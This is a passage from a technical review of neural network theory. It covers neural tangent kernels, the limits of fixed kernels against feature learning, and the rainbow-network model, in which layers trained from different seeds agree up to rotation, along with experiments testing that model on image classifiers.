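The NTK of an ordinary network also changes during training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for varying numbers of epochs (passes through the data). They then replaced the network with its linear approximation at that point and trained only the approximation. This let them compare the NTK at initialisation with the NTK after different amounts of training.

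After three or four epochs of normal training, the linearised model's error was at most a third of its error with the original NTK. A model linearised after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched the fully trained network. So a kernel can describe most of the later training quite well, but the network learned that kernel from the data.

The large learning rates in ordinary training are one possible reason for the difference. Fort and colleagues tested this by continuing normal training at a very low rate. This still did better than linearised training in the first few epochs, but the advantage disappeared after that.

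They also copied partly trained networks and trained each pair of copies on differently ordered data. The earlier they made the copies, the more the final NTKs differed. The kernel a network learns therefore depends partly on chance events early in training, and the fixed-kernel theory cannot describe this dependence.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that a residual network closely matched its linear approximation on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. But they used 1,024 channels in every layer and a learning rate small enough for the theory to apply. In their experiments, the approximation improved with width and got worse with more training data. The two results are compatible. The NTK seems to describe very wide networks well when they are trained with a small learning rate, but it seems to describe the early training of ordinary networks poorly.

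### The cost of choosing features before using the labels

Even with infinitely many features, keeping them fixed can matter a great deal when data is limited. The standard example is a single-index target, a function that depends only on the input's position along one unknown direction. Simon and colleagues count multi-index models, the wider family that includes these targets, among the solvable settings for a theory of deep learning.

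Let the inputs be random points on a sphere of radius √p in p dimensions, and let the label be y = ⟨v, x⟩³ for an unknown unit vector v. This target is the sum of a linear part and a purely cubic part, and for large p the cubic part makes up about 40% of the target's variance.

With n examples, and with f₀ removed, kernel regression returns a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, xᵢ). The labels affect only the weights. There are about p³/6 independent purely cubic functions on the sphere, and as v varies over all directions, the cubic part of the target spreads evenly over them. On average over v, a space spanned by n functions can therefore capture at most a fraction 6n/p³ of the cubic part. This holds for every fixed kernel, so the number of examples needed must grow as p³. For a target with a part of degree q, the exponent is q.

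A network that changes its features can do far better here. The average of yx over the training examples points approximately along v, because the linear part of the target makes y correlate with ⟨v, x⟩. The error in this average, relative to its length, is about 1.3√(p/n), so the number of examples needed to find v grows only in proportion to p. For a ReLU neuron with random starting weights, the first gradient step is roughly proportional to this average. Once the network has found v, it only has to fit a function of one variable.

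With p = 100 and n = 10,000, a fixed kernel captures at most 6% of the cubic part on average, so it misses over a third of the target's variance. A good one-variable fit along the direction of the average of yx, which has a relative error of 13%, would miss only about 3% of the variance.

The gap between exponents of 3 and 1 depends on the target having a linear part. Without one, the average of yx tends to zero, the first gradient step contains much less information about v, and feature learning needs more examples. Real data may also have far fewer effective dimensions than data on a sphere, which would help the kernel. Still, the example shows that a single RKHS does not capture a network's ability to choose its own directions, which larger function classes such as Barron spaces are meant to describe.

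### Depth

Fixed kernels also fail to explain why depth helps in fully connected networks. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) studies how quickly the eigenvalues of these kernels decay. On a sphere, the eigenfunctions range from smooth to rapidly oscillating. A function's squared RKHS norm is the sum of its squared coefficients on these eigenfunctions, each divided by the matching eigenvalue, so the rate of decay determines how much fine detail a function of limited norm can have.

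"Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes" proves that the eigenvalues of deep fully connected ReLU kernels decay at the same rate as those of two-layer ones, so extra layers make essentially no difference to what the kernel can approximate. The kernel limit therefore loses an advantage of deep networks, which can provably approximate certain functions more efficiently than shallow ones.

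The result is about fully connected networks. How a network's units are connected can still matter, as the example from Daniely and colleagues shows. Depth helps convolutional kernels a little. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5% for kernels with five, seven and ten layers.

### How well do fixed kernels classify images?

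Researchers have often used CIFAR-10 to measure the gap between kernels and networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, by Arora and colleagues (2019), gave the first efficient exact algorithm for the NTK of a convolutional network. Its accuracy was about 6 percentage points below that of the matching finite network, once they had removed features such as batch normalisation from the network. Shankar and colleagues then improved on the earlier kernels considerably. Their comparison includes these scores, where "flips" means adding mirror images to the training data:

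| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel on pixels | 57.4% |
| Convolutional NTK, flips | 81.4% |
| Convolutional initialisation kernel, flips | 82.2% |
| The same kind of kernel on features extracted from image patches, flips | 88.9% |
| Ten-layer convolutional kernel, flips | 89.8% |
| Matching ten-layer network, flips | 93.4% |
| Matching ten-layer network, flips, crops and cutouts | 96.0% |

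Quoting only the scores below 83% would be unfair, because the best kernel here is 3.6 points behind the matching network when both use the same flips. That kernel is also a form of initialisation kernel, one that corresponds to training only the readout, and it does much better than the convolutional NTK. So architecture and preprocessing can matter more than whether the theory includes training the lower layers.

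The kernel's 89.8% accuracy depends on whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels. With simpler preprocessing, the five-layer kernel's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while the five-layer network's fell only from 89.8% to 87.8%. Shankar and colleagues also tuned one setting on the test images, which raised accuracy by about 0.3 points there and by a similar amount on a separate test set.

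Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* that kernel scores of 87% to 90% rely on a step that adapts the method to the statistics of image patches. They reached the same range with a single layer of patches and a linear classifier. These kernels build their features from the images, though not from the labels, so they are not strictly fixed.

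Adlam and colleagues later raised the record for a fixed kernel to 91.2% by expanding the training set 20-fold with altered copies of the images. Such expansion is much harder for kernels than for networks, because 100 versions of every image would make the table of kernel values 10,000 times larger. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from limited computing power, and Shankar and colleagues leave open whether it reflects a fundamental limit. On Tiny ImageNet, which has harder images, the best accuracy that Adlam and colleagues report is 44.7%.

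Kernels that can learn have since reached higher accuracy. In *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024) train models that have no weights or features. Training directly adjusts the table of inner products at each layer, with a penalty for moving away from what the fixed recursion would give. An earlier version reached 92.7%, and adding random noise to the tables and training for longer raised this to 94.5%, close to the roughly 95% of standard residual networks. The architecture and training differ from those of the 91.2% kernel, so learning may not account for the whole gain. But the result does suggest that the older methods are limited mainly by keeping their kernels fixed, rather than by using kernels at all.

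### Fine-tuning is a better fit

The linear approximation may work better for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model a little further on a new task. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the infinite-width theorems apply when a network is linearised at random weights, while the support for linearising at pretrained weights is empirical. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when a regulariser encourages linear behaviour, but notes that earlier experiments did not always find such behaviour. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes a check for lazy behaviour in the language model LLaMA-3-8B, and notes that kernel behaviour in prompt-based fine-tuning depends on the prompts and the scale of training.

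This agrees with what Fort and colleagues found in ResNet20, where the linear approximation worked much better once the network had learned useful features. But the kernel in fine-tuning comes from the gradients of the pretrained model, so it depends on what that model learned. We cannot infer from the theorems about random networks whether another pretraining seed would produce the same kernel. Runs that start from the same pretrained model share both the kernel and f₀. If training were exactly linear and the runs used the same data, they would end with the same function.

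## How can a kernel be learned and still not depend on the seed?

Fixed kernels agree across seeds because training barely changes the hidden layers. The averaging argument also applies when training shapes the distribution of a layer's neurons, as long as the neurons are independent draws from it. If every seed led to the same learned distribution, individual neurons would still differ between seeds, but the kernels of wide networks would agree. Guth and colleagues built the rainbow model on this idea. Depth makes this harder because each layer has to suit the particular neurons that the seed produced in the layer below.

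### One layer with learned weights

In the same ReLU layer, with Gaussian weights of variance 1 in every direction, the kernel between two inputs of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart is 0.304. The kernel of each input with itself is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.61.

Now suppose training quadruples the weights' variance along the first input. Gaussian weights with covariance C act on x as variance-1 weights act on C^(1/2)x, so the layer effectively stretches its inputs by a factor of two in that direction. The angle between the two inputs shrinks to 41 degrees, and the kernel value, divided by the geometric mean of the two inputs' kernel values with themselves, rises to 0.79. If training quadruples the variance in the perpendicular direction instead, the angle grows to 74 degrees and the ratio falls to 0.47. In a wide layer, the kernel therefore depends on what the layer learned, but hardly at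 all on the seed.

The vector h(x) holds the activations of one finite layer of width d, divided by √d, so the layer's kernel is ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩. The vector φ(x) holds the features of an infinitely wide layer with the same weight distribution. Many lists of features give the infinite layer's kernel. Guth and colleagues use the list from kernel principal component analysis, where the average product of any two different features is zero and the features are ordered from largest to smallest average square. This φ is the same for every seed. Because the kernels of h and φ are nearly equal, some rotation maps h close to φ.

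To find the best rotation, let A be a linear map that takes the d activations into the space of φ and preserves lengths. Averaged over inputs, the squared error is

E‖A h(x) − φ(x)‖² = E‖h(x)‖² + E‖φ(x)‖² − 2 E⟨φ(x), A h(x)⟩.

Only the last term depends on A. Let M = E[φ(x) h(x)ᵀ] be the cross-covariance, whose entries are the average product of each feature with each neuron. Its singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ, pairs perpendicular directions vᵢ in the activations with perpendicular directions uᵢ in φ, with a strength sᵢ ≥ 0 for each pair. The last term is −2 Σ sᵢ⟨uᵢ, A vᵢ⟩. An inner product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1, so the best A sends every vᵢ to uᵢ. This gives A = UVᵀ and leaves an error of E‖h(x)‖² + E‖φ(x)‖² − 2 Σ sᵢ, which is the squared Procrustes distance without centring.

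We can check the formula on the earlier pair of two-neuron networks. On the two inputs, one network has activations (3, 4) and (5, 0), and the other has (5, 0) and (3, 4). M, summed over the inputs, has rows (30, 20) and (20, 0). Its singular values are 40 and 10, which add up to 50. The squared lengths also add up to 50 in each network, so the error is 50 + 50 − 2 × 50 = 0. The rotation has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and it swaps (3, 4) with (5, 0).

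A readout can cancel the rotation. If f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ is the function we want, the finite network can use the readout Aᵀθ, because ⟨Aᵀθ, h(x)⟩ = ⟨θ, A h(x)⟩ ≈ f(x).

### Why later layers have to rotate

A neuron in the second layer computes ⟨w, h(x)⟩ before applying its nonlinearity, so it acts as a small readout of the first layer, and its weights must match that layer's rotation too. If the task depends on a direction v in φ, the corresponding direction in the activations is Aᵀv, which differs from seed to seed.

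Copying the second layer's weights from one trained network to another without accounting for the rotation can lose almost everything the layer has learned. Suppose the first layer has width 512, and training has raised the variance of the second layer's weights from 1 to 100 along the direction needed in the first network. Suppose also that the direction needed in the second network, which started from a different seed, is random relative to that one. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with 512 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average squared overlap with any one axis is 1/512, or about 0.002. The variance of the copied weights along the direction needed in the second network would therefore average only 1 + 99/512, or about 1.2.

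Untrained networks do not have this problem, because their weights are drawn from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Rotation leaves this distribution unchanged, so we can draw each layer independently, as the fixed-kernel recursion does. Layers need to match only once training has made them favour some directions.

### The deep model

Guth and colleagues first define an infinitely wide network that is the same for every seed. It starts from φ₀(x) = x. Layer j has a distribution πⱼ of weight vectors w, which act on the features φⱼ₋₁ of the layer below, and its kernel is

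kⱼ(x, x′) = E[σ(⟨w, φⱼ₋₁(x)⟩) σ(⟨w, φⱼ₋₁(x′)⟩)],

where the average is over w drawn from πⱼ. The features φⱼ are the principal-component features of this kernel.

A rainbow network of finite width is a random approximation to the infinite one, and we build it from the bottom up:

1. Draw the first layer's neurons independently from π₁.
2. Feed inputs through the layer and compute the rotation A₁ that best carries its activations h₁ onto φ₁.
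3. Draw the second layer's neurons independently from π₂, as the rows of a table W′₂, and set the actual weights to W₂ = W′₂A₁.
4. Continue in the same way, with Wⱼ = W′ⱼAⱼ₋₁. After the last hidden layer, J, rotate the shared readout θ to match.

The factor A₁ undoes the first layer's rotation, since W₂h₁(x) = W′₂A₁h₁(x) ≈ W′₂φ₁(x). The second layer's weights depend on the first layer's only through A₁. Given the first layer, the neurons in the second are independent of one another, so the averaging argument applies again.

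In a Gaussian rainbow network, each πⱼ is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Cⱼ. In the coordinates of a particular finite network, this covariance becomes Ĉⱼ = Aⱼ₋₁ᵀCⱼAⱼ₋₁, and the weights are

Wⱼ = GⱼĈⱼ^(1/2),

where the entries of Gⱼ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The seed supplies Gⱼ and learning supplies Cⱼ. Statisticians call noise "white" if it has equal variance in every direction and "coloured" otherwise, which is presumably where the rainbow comes from.

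In the formula, Ĉⱼ^(1/2) first amplifies some directions and suppresses others. If Cⱼ has 30 large eigenvalues and the rest are close to zero, this reduces the layer's input to about 30 numbers. Gⱼ and the nonlinear function then expand those numbers into many random features, from which the next layer can extract nonlinear combinations. A deep Gaussian rainbow network alternates these learned reductions with random expansions.

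With ReLU neurons, each expansion has the arc-cosine kernel, applied to the reduced inputs z = Cⱼ^(1/2)φⱼ₋₁(x). If every Cⱼ is the identity, the angle between two reduced inputs depends only on the kernel of the layer below. This gives the fixed recursion, for which Bietti and Bach found that extra layers make essentially no difference. With a learned Cⱼ, two pairs of inputs can have the same kernel value in one layer and different values in the next, as the 60-degree example showed. Bietti and Bach's result then no longer applies, but this does not prove that depth helps.

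### How fast a single layer converges

Theorem 1 is the one-layer result of Guth and colleagues already described, which bounds the kernel's mean squared error by a constant divided by the width. The rate for the features also depends on how quickly their average squares λ₁, λ₂, … decrease. If λₘ falls at least as fast as 1/m^α for some α > 1, then

E‖A h(x) − φ(x)‖² ≤ c/d^η, where η = (α − 1)/(2(2α − 1)).

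At α = 2, η is 1/6, so halving the bound requires 2⁶ = 64 times the width. At α = 1.1, η is 1/24, and halving the bound requires 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times the width. Guth and colleagues measured decay close to 1/m in trained image networks, which means α is close to 1, so the theorem gives only a very weak guarantee for those networks.

Guth and colleagues suggest, by comparison with a related problem, that it might be possible to double η. But there is a limit to any improvement. The aligned activations A h(x) fill only d dimensions, so they must miss at least the total λₘ beyond the first d features. If λₘ is exactly 1/m^α, this total shrinks as 1/d^(α−1). The table shows how many times wider the layer has to be to halve each quantity:

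| α | Proved bound | Bound with η doubled | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17 million | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 2 |

At α = 1.1, the features converge slowly even with the best possible alignment, but the bound on the kernel's squared error halves each time the width doubles. The kernel converges faster because its squared error, like CKA, gives little weight to weak features.

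In the proof, let T be the table of kernel values for the infinite layer and T̂ the table for the finite one. T̂ is the average of d independent one-neuron tables, each with mean T, so the two typically differ by about 1/√d. The alignment error depends only on T and T̂, but it compares their square roots, and a small change in an eigenvalue near zero can cause a much larger change in its root. For instance, changing an eigenvalue from 0 to 0.0001 changes its root from 0 to 0.01.

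Guth and colleagues therefore replace the best rotation with a smoothed version that only partly aligns directions weaker than a threshold t. Random differences between the tables then contribute an error of about 1/(t√d), and incomplete alignment contributes about t^(1−1/α). The second estimate holds because roughly t^(−1/α) directions are stronger than t, each adds at most t to the error, and all the weaker directions together add about as much again. Lowering t increases the first error and reduces the second. The two balance at t = d^(−α/(2(2α−1))), which gives the exponent η.

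### From one layer to many

Theorem 2 extends the result to rainbow networks of any depth. At each layer, the root-mean-square alignment error has two parts. The layer passes on the error from below, multiplied by at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Cⱼ. It also adds a new error because it has finitely many neurons, and Theorem 1 bounds this part. Adding up the layers gives

E‖Aⱼhⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x)‖² ≤ c (d₁^(−η₁/2) + … + dⱼ^(−ηⱼ/2))²,

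where each layer has its own width and exponent. The kernels converge at every layer, and the output converges to a function in the RKHS of the last kernel. The layers can also widen at different speeds.

The constant in Theorem 1 does not depend on the number of input dimensions. The argument relies on this because layer j takes its inputs from the infinitely many features in φⱼ₋₁. However, the constant in Theorem 2 can grow quickly with depth. If the largest eigenvalue is 4 in each of ten layers, the bound on the root-mean-square error contains a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

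Two wide rainbow networks with the same distributions πⱼ and the same θ have nearly the same kernels and compute nearly the same function, even though both may have changed a great deal in training. In the lazy limit, the kernels also agree, but the outputs still differ because each network starts from a different random function f₀. Rainbow networks avoid this only because the model gives every seed the same readout, up to rotation. If we drew the last weights from an independent Gaussian instead, as at initialisation, the hidden kernels would still converge, but the outputs would vary between seeds as a Gaussian process.

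### Fitting the readout to limited data

Theorem 2 takes the readout as given, but in practice we have to fit it to data. In *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) study a readout fitted by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They let the number of examples, the input dimension and the layer widths grow in proportion, and derive a formula for the test error. The formula depends on the network only through the covariances of its features with one another and with the features that generate the labels.

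They also give a simple recursion for these covariances in Gaussian rainbow networks, which they prove for two hidden layers and conjecture for deeper networks. They let each layer's covariance depend on the weights below in any way, not only through an alignment rotation. In simulations with 1,000-dimensional inputs, the formula matched the measured error even when two layers used identical weights.

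In this setting, a nonlinear rainbow network has the same test error as a linear network with random noise added at each layer. Learned covariances can still reduce the error by emphasising useful directions, but the nonlinear part of the features acts only as noise. Once we have drawn a rainbow network's hidden layers, its features are fixed, so this fits the earlier result for fixed kernels. Those kernels need about p³ examples to learn a cubic target in p dimensions, so a number proportional to p is not enough.

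### Rotations and permutations

Much of the earlier work aligned networks by reordering neurons, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, limit their theory to permutations because these commute with the nonlinear function, whereas general rotations do not. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1 however we then rotate it. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 90 degrees to get (1, 1), ReLU leaves it unchanged, with length √2. Rainbow networks avoid this problem because the rotation comes after the nonlinear function, where the next layer's weights can undo it.

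Matching individual neurons becomes hard in high dimensions. If the weight vectors spread over p dimensions, halving the squared distance to the nearest match takes about √2 times as many neurons per dimension, or 2^(p/2) times as many in total, which is 32 times as many for p = 10 and about 33,000 times as many for p = 30. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) derives its rates from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. These rates depend on the dimension of the set that the weights occupy, so weights that training has concentrated near a few directions are much easier to match.

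Guth and colleagues contrast this with their own rate, which does not depend on the input dimension. This is true for a given α, but α can depend on the dimension. For a ReLU layer with weights of equal variance in every direction and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in p dimensions, the kernel's eigenvalue for patterns of degree k falls as 1/k^(p+2). The number of patterns up to that degree grows as k^(p−1), so α = 1 + 3/(p − 1). At p = 31, α is 1.1, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the width, even with the best rotation.

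Rotations never do worse than permutations, because every permutation is a rotation. But for inputs like these, the features still converge very slowly. The kernel doesn't have this problem, because its squared error falls as one over the width for any p.

### One basin or many?

Alignment also affects how we picture the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the weights. Entezari and colleagues measure the loss along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. Without reordering neurons, the average barrier on CIFAR-10 was 0.49 for a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and 0.90 for ResNet-18. They conjecture that, for wide enough networks, suitable reordering would remove the barriers between most solutions. Their proof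 covers networks with one wide hidden layer at initialisation.

Later experiments removed the barrier for some trained networks, but the networks had to be very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* cites a ResNet-20 with 32 times its usual width. But *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that, for two-layer networks that learn from a teacher network, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent.

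A small barrier does not show that the neurons match. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that the barrier after reordering fell as width increased, while the correlation between paired neurons stayed nearly constant. The barrier also fell without reordering. We would expect these results if networks from different seeds contain different samples of neurons from a common distribution.

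Guth and colleagues go further and argue that if each weight distribution has a single peak, as a Gaussian does, continuous paths without barriers connect all wide rainbow networks. The landscape would then have one connected basin instead of many isolated ones. They argue this briefly, without a formal proof.

In the Gaussian case, we might build such a path from the two networks' random tables. Let G and G′ be the tables for the same layer in each network, and consider cos(a)G + sin(a)G′ as the angle a goes from 0 to 90 degrees. The entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1 at every angle. If we recompute the rotations from the bottom layer up, each point on the path is a rainbow network, and Theorem 2 bounds its error. A full proof would also have to show that the rotations change continuously and that the bound holds simultaneously for every point on the path.

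This path is curved, so the argument does not prove Entezari and colleagues' conjecture, which is about straight lines. At the midpoint of a straight line, averaging two independent weights halves their variance. Researchers had already found curved low-loss paths between trained networks, and the rainbow model could explain them.

In another respect, the rainbow model assumes more than the evidence on permutations supports. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, use the term weak connectivity for existing results, which find a permutation for each pair of networks that may change with the pair. Strong connectivity requires one permutation per network that works with all the others at once. The rainbow model assumes something like strong connectivity for rotations, since it aligns every network to the same φ with a single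 rotation per layer. Sharma and colleagues do report some evidence for strong connectivity in that barriers among three networks fell as width increased.

### Convolutions and symmetry

To cover convolutional networks, Guth and colleagues split each layer into two parts, Wⱼ = LⱼPⱼ. The fixed part Pⱼ collects the patch of activations around each position, and the learned part Lⱼ applies the same weights to every patch. With 64 channels (values per position) and patches of 3 by 3 positions, each neuron has 576 weights. The rainbow model describes Lⱼ, and width now means the number of channels. The rotations mix channels without moving anything in space, so they commute with Pⱼ and the theorems still hold with small changes. The kernel becomes a sum over positions, where each term compares the two images' patches at that position.

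The fixed part can also contain chosen filters. A learned scattering network uses fixed wavelets, which are filters for particular scales and orientations, and learns only how to combine channels. Using fixed wavelets makes the Gaussian model more plausible, because ordinary convolutional networks learn filters that respond to particular orientations and frequencies, which a single Gaussian cannot produce.

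Theorem 3 covers any symmetry g, such as mirror reflection, that acts on inputs as a rotation or reflection. If every weight distribution stays the same under the action of g on the features below, then kⱼ(gx, gx′) = kⱼ(x, x′) at every layer. Suppose that φⱼ₋₁(gx) = Rφⱼ₋₁(x) for some rotation R. Then ⟨w, φⱼ₋₁(gx)⟩ = ⟨Rᵀw, φⱼ₋₁(x)⟩. Since Rᵀw has the same distribution as w, averaging over neurons gives the same kernel, and the same argument applies at the next layer. For Gaussian networks, the condition is that each Cⱼ commutes with R.

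For mirror symmetry, a neuron that responds to a left-leaning edge must be as likely as one that responds to the edge's mirror image, but neither neuron has to be symmetric itself. A finite rainbow network is therefore only approximately symmetric, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Reflecting the input leaves the output unchanged only if the readout is symmetric too. Ordinary convolutions, by contrast, build in translation symmetry exactly by using the same weights at every position.

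### What the model assumes

Theorem 2 assumes that all seeds share the same weight distributions, and derives that they also share the same kernels. It shows how agreement between seeds can carry over from one layer to the next despite the rotations, but it does not show that separate training runs reach the same distributions.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Kernels and aligned activations converge at every layer | Proved for rainbow networks |
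| Outputs converge to one function | Proved if seeds share an aligned readout |
| Symmetric weight distributions give symmetric kernels | Proved |
| Seeds learn the same distributions, up to rotation | Assumed, but true at initialisation |
| Neurons are independent, given the layers below | Assumed, but true at initialisation |
| Wide networks lie in one connected basin | Argued informally for single-peaked distributions |

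The independence assumption is probably stronger than necessary. Guth and colleagues note that Theorem 2 still holds for dependent neurons if their weights, taken together, approach the distribution πⱼ as the layer widens. They also cite a proof that neurons in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer stay independent for any finite training time. Another result they cite suggests that independence fails when training continues indefinitely, because the trained network then approximates its target better than independent samples could. This makes sense because neurons can correct one another's errors only if their weights depend on one another.

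*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* has the same gap. It proves that training leaves the weights of two-layer networks independent enough for its argument to work, but it has to assume independence for deeper networks.

The Gaussian version is more restrictive. Schröder and colleagues agree with Guth and colleagues that it describes only some trained networks, and they consider identifying those networks an open problem. Even where it applies, the theory does not predict the covariances Cⱼ. Guth and colleagues estimate them from trained networks, so explaining why different seeds lead to the same covariances would require a theory of training.

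## Do trained networks behave like rainbow networks?

The rainbow model assumes that layers depend on one another only through alignment rotations, and that the neurons in a layer are drawn independently from a distribution shared by all seeds. Guth and colleagues tested parts of these assumptions on image classifiers. The Gaussian version described one specially designed architecture fairly well on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet at practical widths.

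That architecture is the learned scattering network, which learns only how to combine channels. Each layer applies five fixed filters to each combination, one that blurs it and four wavelets at different orientations. The wavelets produce complex numbers, and the nonlinear function takes their absolute values. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) introduced the design in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* and matched the accuracy of the residual network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The main version that Guth and colleagues use has seven hidden layers and scores 92% on CIFAR-10, against 91% for ResNet-20.

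### Aligned activations converge, with exceptions

Guth and colleagues trained scattering networks on CIFAR-10 over a 64-fold range of widths. They used a wide trained network in place of an infinitely wide one, which cannot be trained, and rotated the other networks' activations to match those of the wide network. The remaining error decreased at all seven layers as width increased.

They fitted each rotation on the training images and measured its error on the test images. A rotation that fits only chance similarities would not reduce the error on new images, so this avoids the bias that inflates raw CKA in wide layers.

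For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the error also fell at most layers, but in the last few it stayed close to the mean squared length of the activations, a relative error of about 1. When both sets of activations are scaled to a mean squared length of 1, the relative error equals 2 − 2s, where s is the Procrustes similarity, so a relative error of 1 means a similarity of only 0.5. The error in these layers was still falling slowly at the largest width, so even wider networks might converge.

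Theorem 2 predicts that activations converge, so this experiment tests the model's conclusion and only indirectly its assumptions. Guth and colleagues conjecture that, conversely, convergence implies that layers depend on one another through rotations. They kept the learning rate and batch size fixed as the networks grew, and note that other choices would probably lead to a different limit.

### Different seeds learn similar covariances

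A more direct test is to compare the weights. The weight covariance of a layer is the average of wwᵀ over its neurons, but its coordinates depend on the network's random seed. Guth and colleagues therefore rotated the covariances into common coordinates before comparing them. The rotations take a lot of computation in wide networks, so they used scattering networks with only three hidden layers, which reach 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

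Measured covariances are very noisy because a layer often has about as many input dimensions as neurons. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and let γ be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of neurons. For large layers with γ up to 1, the eigenvalues of the measured covariance spread from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², following the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. At γ = 1, the range is 0 to 4. Pooling the neurons of 50 networks divides γ by 50, which narrows the range to 0.74 to 1.30.

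In the trained networks, most eigenvalues followed this noise pattern, and their spread narrowed as Guth and colleagues pooled more networks. A group of larger eigenvalues lay above the noise and decayed exponentially, and it was visible even in a single network. In the second layer, projecting the weights onto about 30 of the 128 directions did not reduce accuracy, so those directions held all the useful information.

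Guth and colleagues then trained ten networks at each of several widths and compared their average covariance with that of ten much wider networks. The difference shrank as a power of the width. This supports the assumption that networks trained from different seeds share a weight distribution up to rotation, but only for its second moments. Distributions with the same covariance can still differ in shape, and the covariance does not show whether neurons are independent.

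Low-rank covariances also appeared in deeper networks trained on ImageNet. In both a ten-layer scattering network and ResNet-18, the scale of the exponential decay grew from about 10 directions in early layers to about 60 in late ones.

In the seven-layer network, the labels seem to affect the weight covariances more in deeper layers than in early ones. Guth and colleagues projected a layer's weights onto the leading principal components of its input activations, which they can compute without using the labels directly. In early layers, this kept almost as much of the weights' variance and of the accuracy as projecting onto the best directions, which are the principal directions of the weight covariance itself. It worked less well in deeper layers. The early covariances may therefore be similar across seeds largely because the networks are trained on the same images.

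### Are the weights Gaussian?

In a Gaussian rainbow network, each layer's weights are W = GC^(1/2), where G is white noise and C is the layer's weight covariance. If trained networks fit this description, multiplying their weights by the inverse of C^(1/2) should leave white noise. Guth and colleagues aligned 50 seven-layer networks and did this using the same C for each layer across all 50.

In the first test, the weights projected onto single eigenvectors of the covariance had roughly normal histograms. This is weak evidence, because each projection adds up many weights and so would have been close to normal before training too, even though the networks started from uniformly distributed weights. The histograms mainly show that training kept the projections close to normal.

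They then compared the eigenvalues of the whitened weights with the Marchenko–Pastur range. The share outside it was 2% at layer 2, 4% at layer 4 and 8% at layer 6. Before whitening, it was over 25% at layer 6, so the covariance accounts for most of the departure from white noise. But the same range applies to any independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and finite fourth moments, including coin flips of +1 and −1, so the comparison doesn't show that the weights are Gaussian. Guth and colleagues say that the trained weights are not exactly Gaussian, and argue only that the Gaussian is an acceptable model for them.

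In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) trained 1,000 networks per setting to recognise handwritten digits, mostly with three hidden layers of ten neurons. After training, the weights no longer fitted independent draws from a single Gaussian. In networks with Gaussian starting weights, simple statistics such as the sum of all squared weights moved an average of 64 standard errors from their starting values, and they moved further in later layers.

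A Gaussian with correlated weights did much better. Hirst and Ramgoolam allowed any correlations that stay the same when one reorders the neurons, which leaves 13 parameters. They fitted these to sums of weights and of products of two weights, then predicted 39 sums of products of three or four weights. Most predictions were well within one standard deviation (across runs) of the measured averages.

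The fit got worse as layer width increased from 10 to 640 neurons, particularly for the sums of cubed and fourth-power weights. This seems to conflict with the finding of Guth and colleagues that the Gaussian model improves with width, but one reason for caution is that the test becomes stricter in wide layers. If the entries are nearly independent, the relative spread of these sums across runs is inversely proportional to width, so the same percentage error would be 64 times as many standard deviations at width 640 as at width 10.

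Second, Hirst and Ramgoolam pool the weights of different seeds without rotating them, which can make even a perfect Gaussian rainbow layer look non-Gaussian. Suppose each seed's weights have variance 1 in every direction, and one direction has additional variance equal to the sum of these. If that direction is random relative to the neurons, the variance of a single weight is 1 + z², where z is approximately a standard normal variable that differs between weights and seeds. The average variance is 2, and a Gaussian with that variance has an average fourth power of 3 × 2² = 12. The pooled weights have an average fourth power of 3 × E[(1 + z²)²] = 18. A poor Gaussian fit to the pooled weights is therefore not strong evidence against the rainbow model.

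### Replacing all the hidden neurons

If the covariances contain what a layer has learned, we should be able to replace its neurons with random ones drawn using the same covariances. Guth and colleagues estimated the covariances and readout from a single trained network and sampled a new Gaussian rainbow network from them.

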